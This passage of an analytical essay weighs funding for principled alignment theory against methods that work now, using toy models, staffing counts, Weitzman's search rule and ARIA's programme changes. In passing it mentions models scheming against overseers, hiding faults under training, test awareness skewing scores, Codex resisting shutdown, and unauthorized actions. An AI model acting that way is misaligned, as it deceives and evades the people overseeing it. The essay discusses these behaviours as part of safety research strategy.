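Lowering r from 0.5 changes the necessary deadline more than raising it does. Raising r to 0.9 brings the deadline forward by less than a year and a half, while lowering it to 0.2 pushes it back by almost five years. If r is below 0.133, principled work is the worse choice even if it is certain to finish in time. For the person with mixed deadlines, whose F is 17%, r would have to be nearly 0.8 for principled work to be the better choice, which is a high value to expect of a method that nobody has found.

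New evidence about usable methods can change the answer just as much. Suppose someone concludes from the next few models that better usable methods will not be enough, and moves 0.1 of probability from the middle world to the hard world. Usable work is then worth 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, principled work is worth 0.4 × 0.10 × 0.5 × F, and the break-even point is 0.15, the same as if r had risen to 0.9. If they instead conclude that newer models really are better behaved and move 0.1 the other way, the break-even point rises to 0.5. This is why the disagreement over whether newer models improved because of training or test awareness matters so much to the choice.

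Researchers can learn something about r before any principled method is complete. They could repeat the kind of test that sparse autoencoders failed. People who believe they understand why a method works would write down where it will break on the next model, before anyone has run it, and researchers would compare their predictions with those of people who know only the method's past scores. If the first group regularly predicted better, that would be a good reason to raise r. So would an explanation that scored above zero on the strictest of Leo Gao's tests and still held for the next generation of models.

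Pressure is a harder test, because training against an explanation may only teach a model to hide its faults. Researchers could build a model with a known fault, train it against the explanation, and check whether the whole fault is gone or only the part the explanation detects. The best evidence of whether companies would adopt a method is what they already do with safety measures that make a model slower or more expensive, especially when a competitor does without them.

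## What one more researcher adds

In the invented example so far, usable and principled work have been equally crowded, but some kinds of alignment research employ hundreds of people and others only a handful. The next person usually adds less to a crowded field, because the people already there have taken the easiest and most promising projects. So a line of work can be a good choice partly because of its *neglectedness*, meaning how little effort it already receives.

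One way to put a number on this is to assume that a field's results, R, grow with the logarithm of the number of people in it, N:

R = k × ln N

If the value a field produces grows as k log N, where N is the number of researchers and k is larger for more promising fields, then one more person adds about k / N. If two fields are equally promising and one has nine times as many people, a newcomer adds nine times as much to the smaller one. Doubling a field always adds the same amount, so five people joining a field of five achieve as much as fifty joining an equally promising field of fifty. The logarithmic curve is only an assumption, but it reflects the idea that good projects run out gradually.

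### Counting researchers

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by Arb Research, lists dozens of research agendas and, for most of them, estimates the number of full-time researchers. Its page *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people do the kind of work that Google DeepMind's team has taken up. The survey estimates 1 to 10 people each for the theory that Wentworth and Lorell work on (*Natural abstractions*) and for ARC's theoretical research (*Heuristic explanations*).

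Some principled fields are much larger. The survey estimates that 10 to 100 people work on *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, which covers mathematical guarantees of the kind ARIA hoped for, and 100 to 200 on *Reverse engineering*, which is close to ambitious interpretability. Its largest estimate is more than 500 people "in some sense" for "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by optimizing its outputs, as RLHF does. Post-training teams at most AI companies do this work.

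In the example, principled work is better if F, the chance of finishing in time, is above 0.27. To allow for crowding, we multiply that threshold by the number of people in the principled field and divide it by the number in the usable field. The table uses the midpoint of each range.

| Principled field | Midpoint | Break-even F against pragmatic interpretability (45 people) | Break-even F against iterative alignment (500 people) |
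|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Heuristic explanations | 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 55 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Reverse engineering | 150 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

Pragmatic interpretability has eight or nine times as many people as natural abstractions, which lowers the break-even value of F from 27% to 3%. With a deadline three years away, F is 3.4%, so principled work is slightly better. For the person with mixed deadlines, F is 17%, so principled work is worth about five times as much as usable work.

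This result is a better reason to lower u than to raise D. If we kept u and raised D eightfold, one research group would add 82 percentage points to the chance that the theory eventually succeeds, which is absurd. It makes more sense to keep D at 0.10 and conclude that the next group adds only about 0.0012, instead of 0.01, to usable methods in the middle world.

Principled work's narrow win at three years disappears if a whole group joins. If ten people took up natural abstractions, the field would nearly triple, and the last of them would add less than the first. Its results would grow by k × ln(15.5 / 5.5), or about 1.04k, while the same ten people would add about 0.20k to pragmatic interpretability. That is a fivefold advantage, which puts the break-even point at 5%. At five years, where F is 14%, principled work still wins easily.

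### How far to trust the counts

The ranges are so wide that the midpoints mean little. The break-even point is 0.09 if natural abstractions has 10 people and pragmatic interpretability has 30, but 0.004 if they have 1 and 60. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that Alex Altair's agent foundations group had 1 to 10 people, and Altair replied that the right number was 2.

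Arb Research's team describe themselves as non-specialists who spent about two hours on each entry. One reader reported that a section of the 2025 survey listed papers that do not seem to exist. The team also admit that they mostly capture work far enough along to become a paper, so they may have missed some early theoretical work.

The order reverses if we count papers instead of people. The survey lists ten outputs for natural abstractions and only three for pragmatic interpretability. But it puts much of the practical work on models' internals under other headings, such as activation engineering, which has 15, and lie detection, which has 11. The number of people improving usable interpretability methods is therefore probably well above 60, which strengthens the case for theory. The survey's *Theory* page lists 65 papers across nine agendas, while sparse coding, the research that produced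 sparse autoencoders, has 44 on its own.

The boundaries of the small fields are just as unclear. The ten outputs listed under natural abstractions include a paper on how minds and machines represent the world. It has 33 authors, none of whom the entry names as working on the agenda. If their work also helps show which concepts different minds share, the field is much less neglected than an estimate of 1 to 10 researchers suggests.

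*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety as a whole had about 600 full-time researchers in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. This is hard to reconcile with the survey, whose estimates for iterative alignment and reverse engineering alone add up to at least 600. One reader of the growth analysis thought it left out dozens of organizations. If the number of people on usable methods has doubled since 2022, then under logarithmic returns a newcomer adds half as much as one did then.

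### Why a small field may not be a bargain

A field may be small because informed people have looked at it and left. Ten years ago, agent foundations was close to the centre of AI safety research, but MIRI later gave it up as its main work because its leaders lost hope in it. If they were right, the low N is a sign of a low k, and a calculation that uses only N counts the benefit of joining a small field but ignores why it is small. The eightfold advantage of natural abstractions would disappear if the theory were an eighth as promising as the example assumes, with D at about 0.012 instead of 0.10. Many sceptics would probably put D even lower.

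A field can also be small for other reasons. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) suggests that problems which company leaders and policymakers find hard to understand are often hard for researchers and funders to understand too, so few people work on them. Gao's complaint about poor incentives in ambitious interpretability is similar. To tell these explanations apart, a funder could ask how many people with the right skills have tried the work and why they stopped. It is a much worse sign if most of them ran out of ideas than if they ran out of money.

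ARC shows that a small group can make progress. One of its researchers wrote on its website that in 2025 ARC was making theoretical progress at the fastest pace since the researcher first interned there in 2022. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a difficulty that might have been a good reason to leave. An explanation of a network has limited room, so it should cover what matters for the network's performance. But scheming may not affect performance, and the explanation still has to cover it without covering everything else that doesn't affect performance. A commenter who had since returned to ARC wrote that it had much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025. ARC's staff are probably among the most optimistic judges of its work, but they also know it best.

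Extra people may also not help because they cannot speed up steps that must be done one after another, as in Soares's toy model. The logarithmic formula has no term for this. The formula may be a fair guide to D, since more theorists can try more ideas, but putting more people on the same idea won't necessarily raise F.

The formula is least reliable for the smallest fields. Taken literally, it makes joining a nearly empty field almost infinitely valuable, but a theorist working alone has nobody to check proofs, suggest counterexamples or train newcomers. On Rohin Shah's logistic curve, the chance of success rises slowly at first, so one more person adds very little to a field that has barely started. If a theory needs ten people before it makes progress, the sixth is worth adding only if four more will follow. A funder who can hire a whole group therefore has a better reason to choose a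 tiny field than an individual deciding alone.

### Who is suited to the work

Staffing figures also treat researchers as interchangeable. *Agent foundations* explains that many people don't "get" agent foundations work because it studies a real-world phenomenon, agents, with methods that are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical. Unlike mathematicians, theorists of agency can't work from axioms that describe nothing real. Being good at mathematics or at training models is therefore not enough to do this work.

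The economic principle of *comparative advantage* is that people should do the work where they give up the least, which may not be the work that is most valuable on average. For the person with mixed deadlines, a typical theorist's work is worth about five times a typical usable-methods researcher's, after allowing for crowding. An engineer who would be only a tenth as productive as a typical theorist should stay in engineering, because their theoretical work would be worth about half as much. Anyone who would be at least a fifth as productive as a typical theorist should switch. A mathematician who would be a typical theorist but only 30% as productive as a typical engineer at running experiments should choose theory without much hesitation.

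These percentages are invented, and people rarely know their own until they have tried both kinds of work. The principle also limits what funders can do. If only a few dozen people in the world are suited to a theory, a large grant may increase N without producing more results.

### Who would do it anyway?

A researcher's contribution also depends on what would have happened without them. If a company would have found the same remedy three months later, the researcher who finds it now adds only those three months. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, call this *replaceability*. Replaceability counts heavily against working outside the companies on methods that work now, because companies need well-behaved models to sell and already pay hundreds of people to produce them.

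A commenter on Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* suggested that Anthropic's researchers continue their alignment work while people elsewhere move to other work. The commenter thought alignment was on track partly because those researchers were doing a great job. Things would be terrible if everyone stopped, the commenter wrote, but the present level of investment seemed to be working. Hubinger agreed that it was working for now, but repeated that he expected the problem to get substantially harder. He added that Anthropic still relies extensively on people reviewing what models do to catch alignment problems.

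The commenter's advice lowers u for outsiders but doesn't raise D. The commenter thought that if things went wrong, it would be in new ways, mostly outside the classic problem of aligning AI with its developers. Someone who accepts this might leave alignment research instead of moving to principled methods.

If companies would have done three-quarters of an outsider's work anyway, u falls from 0.01 to 0.0025 and the break-even F from 0.27 to 0.07, which corresponds to a deadline of just under four years. Multiplying this by the eightfold advantage from crowding would partly count the same overlap twice. N already includes the staff of AI companies, and a newcomer's contribution is smaller in the formula partly because those staff would do similar work.

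Replaceability is also less of a concern for usable methods that companies are not working on yet. A reader of Dai's essay pointed to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. As the reader interprets it, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies don't yet see but will probably recognize by the time they are about to deploy AI that could transform society, so that the research is ready when they want it. Another reader described their own research agenda, which is to work out how companies are most likely to attempt alignment and how that could go wrong, then explain it clearly enough that the companies avoid the mistake.

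Companies can adopt outside work of this kind quickly because it is designed for models they are already building. A method that costs little might have an r close to 1, whereas the example gives a principled method 0.5. Companies also have little reason to look for faults that would embarrass them. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 exposed behaviour that Anthropic's own ranking of the model gave no reason to expect. But outsiders often lack access to the newest models, as Google DeepMind's team found when it could not investigate why OpenAI's Codex resisted shutdown. A theorist doesn't need that access, so an outsider without it gives up less by choosing theory.

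### Can improving usable methods do harm?

Jha and colleagues show how work on methods that are usable now might do harm, rather than just add nothing. Developers who reduce a language model's tendency to make things up improve its reliability, which also helps people who worry about misinformation. But someone concerned about AI takeover may object because the model also becomes more competent, and a misaligned model that understands its situation better can scheme against its overseers more effectively. On this view, reducing false statements is welcome only if developers also take specific countermeasures.

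Dai makes a more general argument, based on how leaders decide what to release. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and governments can understand them, so they are unlikely to deploy an AI system until the problems appear solved. For most companies, examples include a model saying it wants to cause human extinction or helping people build biological weapons. Other problems are "illegible" because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, and leaders may deploy the system while they remain unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe.

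In the example, with a ten-year deadline, F falls by about 0.65 percentage points for every month that deployment comes forward. Let S again be 0.5, the chance that all the world's principled work together would succeed given unlimited time. Each month then loses 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.0065, or about 0.0005. The block of usable work gains 0.004, so it would have to bring deployment forward by about eight months before it did more harm than good. Few research groups could do that. Crowding changes little, because a group that adds an eighth as much to usable methods probably also speeds up deployment by an eighth as much. Dai would consider each lost month more harmful, since the illegible problems include philosophical questions that even a successful alignment method might not answer.

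Several readers doubted that leaders would wait for legible problems to be solved. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, started calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make leaders deploy a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third pointed out that software companies have rushed their releases ever since programs moved from discs to servers, because they can fix faults later. If these readers are right, solving legible problems makes AI safer without making it arrive sooner.

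Dai answered that the argument still works if we replace legible problems with those likely to delay deployment. The logic then holds, but it covers fewer methods, because any usable method that companies could do without keeps its positive value. Some failures do seem to delay companies, such as the unauthorized actions that led OpenAI and Anthropic to take steps to pause training, so the argument applies to remedies for them. But a remedy that ended a pause a few weeks early would still be far from the eight months in the example.

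Dai warned that work on an illegible problem can quickly turn from useful to harmful if somebody makes that problem legible while other problems remain hidden. A reader objected that this treats legibility as nearly all or nothing. If leaders come to see a problem gradually, trying to solve it is probably a good way to help them see it. Work so far on test awareness seems to fit this description, since researchers who tried to suppress it also showed that it made a model's scores misleading.

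Even problems that everyone can see may be worth solving if harder ones depend on them. In Dai's summary, Paul Christiano defends work on RLHF on the grounds that researchers had to learn to align existing models before they could work on methods that scale to much more capable ones. Dai would ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

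Wentworth was suspicious of arguments that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. He worried more that work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. His main example was RLHF, which can teach a model to hide its faults. This objection doesn't depend on what leaders do, so it holds even if they would deploy anyway. But it applies much less to tools that only measure what a model is doing than to methods that train against a signal.

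Another commenter argued that fear of speeding up AI has stopped people from exploring concrete new ideas for alignment, and has held back progress on neglected problems more than it has slowed AI down. Someone replied that harmful capabilities had advanced more than opportunities had been missed, but conceded that this would be hard to study objectively.

Much of the disagreement is about which problems are hidden and from whom. One reader thought that many people who work on current models would accept Dai's logic but believe that the problems they work on are still invisible to executives and policymakers. They may also expect those problems to become obvious to everyone as AI improves, so they would rather prepare solutions than try to persuade people. Dai is more pessimistic about whether leaders will notice the philosophical problems in time.

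Dai's argument doesn't automatically favour principled methods either. If ARC succeeded and could show leaders that its method worked, the most visible reason for delay would disappear, leaving less time to solve any problems the method did not address. Dai raised this possibility about MIRI, which warns the public mainly about AI takeover. If somebody then made a breakthrough in alignment, policymakers might see no reason to keep holding AI back, even though other serious problems remained.

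For this reason, Dai ranks making hidden problems visible above trying to solve either kind. Leaders are unlikely to deploy AI systems that include a solution to a problem they do not recognize, so r in the example would be very low. Hubinger's model organisms can make a problem visible, but they work best for faults that researchers can already build into a model and measure. The philosophical problems that concern Dai most are much harder to demonstrate this way.

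## What is gained by keeping options open

The calculations so far leave out option value. A funder whose long shot fails can often still fund something safer, so part of the problem is deciding what to try first. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a simple version of this problem, and the solution favours long shots more than most people would guess.

### Weitzman's boxes

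In Weitzman's story, Pandora faces a row of closed boxes. She knows the odds of the possible prizes in each, and can open any box by paying its fee. She opens them one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize. Weitzman was thinking partly of industrial research, where a company might develop two technologies for making the same product but use only the better one.

Pandora's next move could depend on everything she has found so far, so the number of possible plans is enormous. Weitzman proved that she needs only one number for each box, its *reservation price*, z. Suppose she already holds a prize. If its size is exactly z, she doesn't care whether she opens the box, because the fee equals the improvement she can expect:

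cost = E[max(prize − z, 0)]

E means the average over all the prizes the box might contain. Pandora should open the boxes in descending order of z and stop once her best prize is larger than the z of every box still closed.

Suppose research project A is safe, like most work on usable methods, and project B is a long shot, like the search for a principled method. The benefit figures are invented and in arbitrary units.

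| Project | Cost | Prize | Net value alone | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 for certain | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 10 with a chance of 0.1, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 5 |

For A, the equation is 0.2 = 1 − z. For B, it is 0.5 = 0.1 × (10 − z). B has the higher z, so a funder should try it first, even though its net value is lower. If B fails, the funder turns to A:

B first: −0.5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.22

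If the funder starts with A, B is still worth trying afterwards, because it adds 0.1 × (10 − 1) − 0.5 = 0.4:

A first: 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.20

The difference of 0.02 comes from the one-in-ten chance that B succeeds and saves the 0.2 that A would have cost. B's likely failure is no reason to delay trying it, because A will still be available. In Weitzman's own example, one technology is equally likely to save a company 55 or 100, while another has a 20% chance of saving 240 but costs more and takes twice as long. Alone, the safer technology is worth 55.5 and the riskier one only 19.7. But a company that starts with the riskier one can expect 56.3, against 55.9 if it starts with the safer one.

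These gains from choosing the right order are small, under 2% in both cases. Being able to try both projects is worth far more. A funder who had to pick one for good would pick A and get 0.8, so being able to see how one project turns out and then try the other adds 0.42. Only 0.02 of that depends on starting with the long shot.

The rule also favours a long shot only if its prize is larger. When every project either fails or yields the same prize R, a project's reservation price is R minus the ratio of its cost to its chance of success, so the funder should start with the project that has the best chance of success for its cost. Someone who thinks good usable methods would be enough to get through the dangerous period should regard the prizes as roughly equal, and has no reason to start with theory. B's prize of 10 represents the belief that a principled method would be worth much more because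 it would keep working on far more capable systems.

### What a deadline does to the rule

If there is time for only one project, A is better, by 0.8 to 0.5. Weitzman himself noted that his rule does not give the best order if Pandora can open only some of the boxes. He thought that a binding time limit would have a similar effect and push her towards less risky boxes.

Even an uncertain deadline can weaken the case for trying the long shot, B, first. If p is the chance that there is time for a second project, starting with B is worth 0.5 + 0.72p and starting with A is worth 0.8 + 0.4p. The two are equal when p is about 0.94, so a 10% chance that time runs out after one project is enough to put A first.

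The rule can fail badly when boxes have separate deadlines. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two boxes, one that Pandora must open in the first round or lose, and another that can wait until the second. Both have a small chance of a very large prize, but only the expiring box also has a decent consolation prize. The box that can wait has a slightly higher z, so a Pandora who follows the rule opens it first. If the large prize is 100 and its chance is 1%, her expected gain is about 0.01, compared with 1 if she had opened the expiring box. The paper also gives a strategy that always achieves at least half of the best possible result. Pandora chooses in advance a set of boxes that she has time to open, fixes their order, and accepts the first prize above a set threshold.

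The rule also assumes that Pandora can go back to any prize she has found, but a fragile method may stop working before the theory is finished. Suppose there is an even chance that A's prize becomes worthless during B, and that the funder can restore it by paying the 0.2 again. The value of starting with A then falls from 1.20 to 1.11. This is a reason to do theory early and leave work on usable methods until the models that matter exist, provided there is time for both and people still know how to do the usable work when they need it.

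*Pandora's Box Problem Over Time* (Amanatidis, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) studies a general version in which opening a box takes time, and costs, prizes and finds can all change over time. Computing the best plan for this version is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of boxes grows. The paper's fast method guarantees only about a twentieth of the best result, but the guarantee rises to about 73% if the only effect of time is that finds lose value after Pandora opens the box. A simple formula is therefore unlikely to settle the order of real research projects, but a funder can still calculate sensible answers for a handful of them.

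Methods that work now make present models safer while other research continues, an advantage that Weitzman's boxes lack. Weitzman noted that such interim rewards could make it best to start with a cheap, low-risk project, even if the searcher is unlikely to choose it in the end. In the example, A would move ahead of B if it yielded just over 0.02 in benefits during the work on B.

Weitzman's proof also assumes that the projects are independent, so that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, but alignment projects are linked. If Wentworth and Lorell's theory of abstraction succeeded, interpretability researchers would have a better idea of what to look for, and if it failed, other theories might look less promising too. Weitzman thought it plausible that a box whose prize is closely linked to others should be opened earlier, because Pandora learns more from it, but he could not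 turn this into a simple rule. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes later work showing that when prizes can be linked in any way, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best order chosen in advance would achieve.

Pandora opens one box at a time, but different people can work on A and B at once. In the example, doing both at once costs 0.7 and brings in 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, for a net value of 1.20. This is only 0.02 less than the best order gives, and it saves the time of one project. If the deadline is near and there is enough money for both, doing both is worth 50% more than choosing A alone. But a single funder often cannot afford both.

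### Paying a little to find out

Research projects rarely need all their money at the start. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a version of the problem in which Pandora inspects each box in stages, learns more at every stage, and can drop the box at any point. A form of Weitzman's rule still works, in which she recalculates z after each stage and continues with the box whose z is highest. This is the logic behind funding a small trial and the two-week limit that Google DeepMind's interpretability team sets on open-ended exploration.

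The main example shows how much a trial can be worth. With D at 0.10, principled work is worth 0.0026 and usable work 0.004 for the person with mixed deadlines. Suppose 0.10 is an average, with one chance in three that D is 0.3 and two chances in three that the approach is hopeless. If the funder knew that D was 0.3, principled work would be worth 0.0077, nearly twice as much as usable work.

Suppose a trial that takes a tenth of the budget reveals which case is true. The funder puts the rest into principled work if D is 0.3 and into usable work if it is not:

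0.9 × (1/3 × 0.0077 + 2/3 × 0.004) ≈ 0.0047

That is better than spending everything on either kind of work without a trial. The trial would be worthwhile even if it took almost a quarter of the budget. If the funder learned nothing from it, the result would be 0.0036, a loss of a tenth. Theorists often cannot tell whether they are making progress, so it is harder to design an informative trial for them than for people who work on a measurable problem.

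### How ARIA used its option

Britain's research agency ARIA built an option of this kind into its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, and then stopped a large project before it began. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, started from the problem that ordinary safety tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but give little assurance when they find none, because users may do things the testers never tried. In ARIA's original plan, AI systems would help experts build a mathematical model of one part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and specify what counts as safe there. They would also search for proofs that an AI controller met the specification, and the gatekeeper would check those proofs.

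Dalrymple also hoped that a working demonstration would make an international agreement possible. In his simplified strategic model, countries would have good reason to cooperate on the safer route if it took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. He thought people expected it to take 30 years and deliver 3%, and that a successful programme could change those expectations to 13 years and 6%.

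The machine-learning track was to produce the AI components that the whole plan needed. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit organization. First, in April 2025, it offered a total of £1 million to as many as five teams of one or two people, who would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. This was partly to "derisk" the large award, and ARIA warned that it might fund none of them. It therefore spent about a twentieth of the award to put off the decision until it knew more. Applications for the award itself were due by 1 October, and ARIA required each applicant to find outside backers for at least another £3.6 million.

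ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities the track was meant to develop would "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team would add much less. He told colleagues they would probably choose no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

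ARIA could still stop because it had not yet committed the £18 million. It stopped because of news from outside the programme, and Dalrymple did not attribute the decision to anything in the teams' proposals, so the small first stage was useful mainly because it delayed the commitment. Dalrymple also admitted that stopping the selection process so close to the closing date had not occurred to him until he talked with his colleagues. A funder can have the right to stop and fail to use it because everyone is busy with the next step. The remedy is to set a date beforehand on which somebody has to argue that the project should continue.

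ARIA moved the £18 million to its mathematical tools, which include the languages, software and proof checkers that people and AI systems would use to model a system and verify it. This was a large addition, since Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) lists £14.2 million for the call that covered the software platform. The choice follows from the same forecast, because better AI models reduce the need for a specialized machine-learning team but can prove more with good tools, which makes the tools more useful. Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the tools, since a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than an ordinary test. Funders of any alignment project with a long schedule should likewise ask whether AI progress will replace the work or raise its value.

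ARIA also dropped the second stage of its demonstrations in areas such as energy and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show a safer alternative to releasing powerful models to the public, but concluded that progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make "high-risk dual-use AI" openly available. In the second programme thesis, written in May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that carries proofs of its own security. The programme ends in 2027. By November 2026 it was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The newer funding gives ARIA more chances to change course, because it reviews applications in quarterly batches, may make no awards in a batch, and has the teams work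 in eight-week cycles.

The case does not show that stopping was the right decision, because nobody knows what the £18 million organization would have achieved. Part of Dalrymple's forecast has held up well. AI systems have since proved long-open conjectures, so a team hired in 2026 to improve proof search would have had trouble keeping up. The track's job also included building a trustworthy mathematical model of a power grid, and there is less evidence that general-purpose models can do that. ARIA still treats the speed of expansion beyond cybersecurity as an open question.

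ARIA kept funding theory rather than giving it up for usable methods. But its plan now relies more on general-purpose AI models, and it lists their alignment among its uncertainties. It is monitoring whether present alignment methods keep working as AI advances, and whether it should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. This matters because AI helps to write the world model and the specification, which a proof assumes to be correct. The programme therefore depends partly on ordinary safety methods continuing to work, although it began with doubts about them.

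Changing course also has a downside that does not appear in ARIA's budget. The applicants had to plan a new organization, write up to 50 pages and persuade outside funders to make conditional promises. If researchers learn that a funder may cancel an award at the last minute, fewer good teams may apply next time. A funder can reduce this risk by paying for the preparation, as ARIA did for the teams in its first stage.

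### Keeping theory in reserve

A funder can end a theory project in a month, but rebuilding the group later may take years, because its members will have taken other jobs and newcomers will need to learn what they knew. This is the main reason to keep a few small theory groups going, even for a funder who thinks methods that work now are the better bet.

Suppose the person with mixed deadlines will learn in two years whether the deadline is the late one, which is ten years from now and has a 20% chance. If it is, and a small group has been working all along, F is 57% and a block of principled work is worth 0.0085. If there is no group, and hiring and training one takes another two years, only six years of research remain, so F is 22% and the block is worth 0.0033. That is less than the 0.004 for usable work, so the person would still choose usable work after learning that the deadline is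 late.

Now let the small group cost a tenth of the budget, and let the funder hold back the rest until the news comes:

0.9 × (0.2 × 0.0085 + 0.8 × 0.004) ≈ 0.0044

This is about 10% better than planning on usable work alone, and the funder could spend up to about 18% of the budget on the group before the advantage disappeared. Both figures depend on a few people getting through the early steps as fast as many could, which is plausible if each step depends on the one before, but less so if the group is too small to check its own work. They also depend on the funder being able to wait two years to spend most of the money, although work on usable methods may need it sooner.

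AI could take over some of the group's work, which complicates the argument. If AI made every step of the research three times faster from the third year onwards, two years of human work would save only about eight months of later work. The reasoning that led ARIA to drop its machine-learning track would then count against the group. A reserve is worth more if its members concentrate on what AI is likely to do last, such as finding the right definitions and telling a good answer from a convincing bad one. If AI becomes able to do the rest, they will have problems ready for it and be able to judge the results.

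ARIA's programme is one example of a set of small groups. *Funded projects* lists at least 11 active theory projects, many led by one or two academics, on subjects such as ways to describe uncertain systems and to certify AI agents. At least seven others have closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on the learning theory of AI safety. A project may have closed only because its grant ended, but its researchers are no longer in reserve unless somebody else funds them.

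The cost grows quickly because nobody knows which theory will matter. Funding five groups at a tenth of the budget each would take half of it, and that money would come out of work on usable methods, which has an 80% chance of being the better choice on these deadlines. For this to be worthwhile in the example, the best of the five groups would have to be worth about 0.024 once the late deadline was confirmed, nearly three times as much as a typical group. A funder with a modest budget can probably afford to keep one theory group going, perhaps two, and will have to let the others close.
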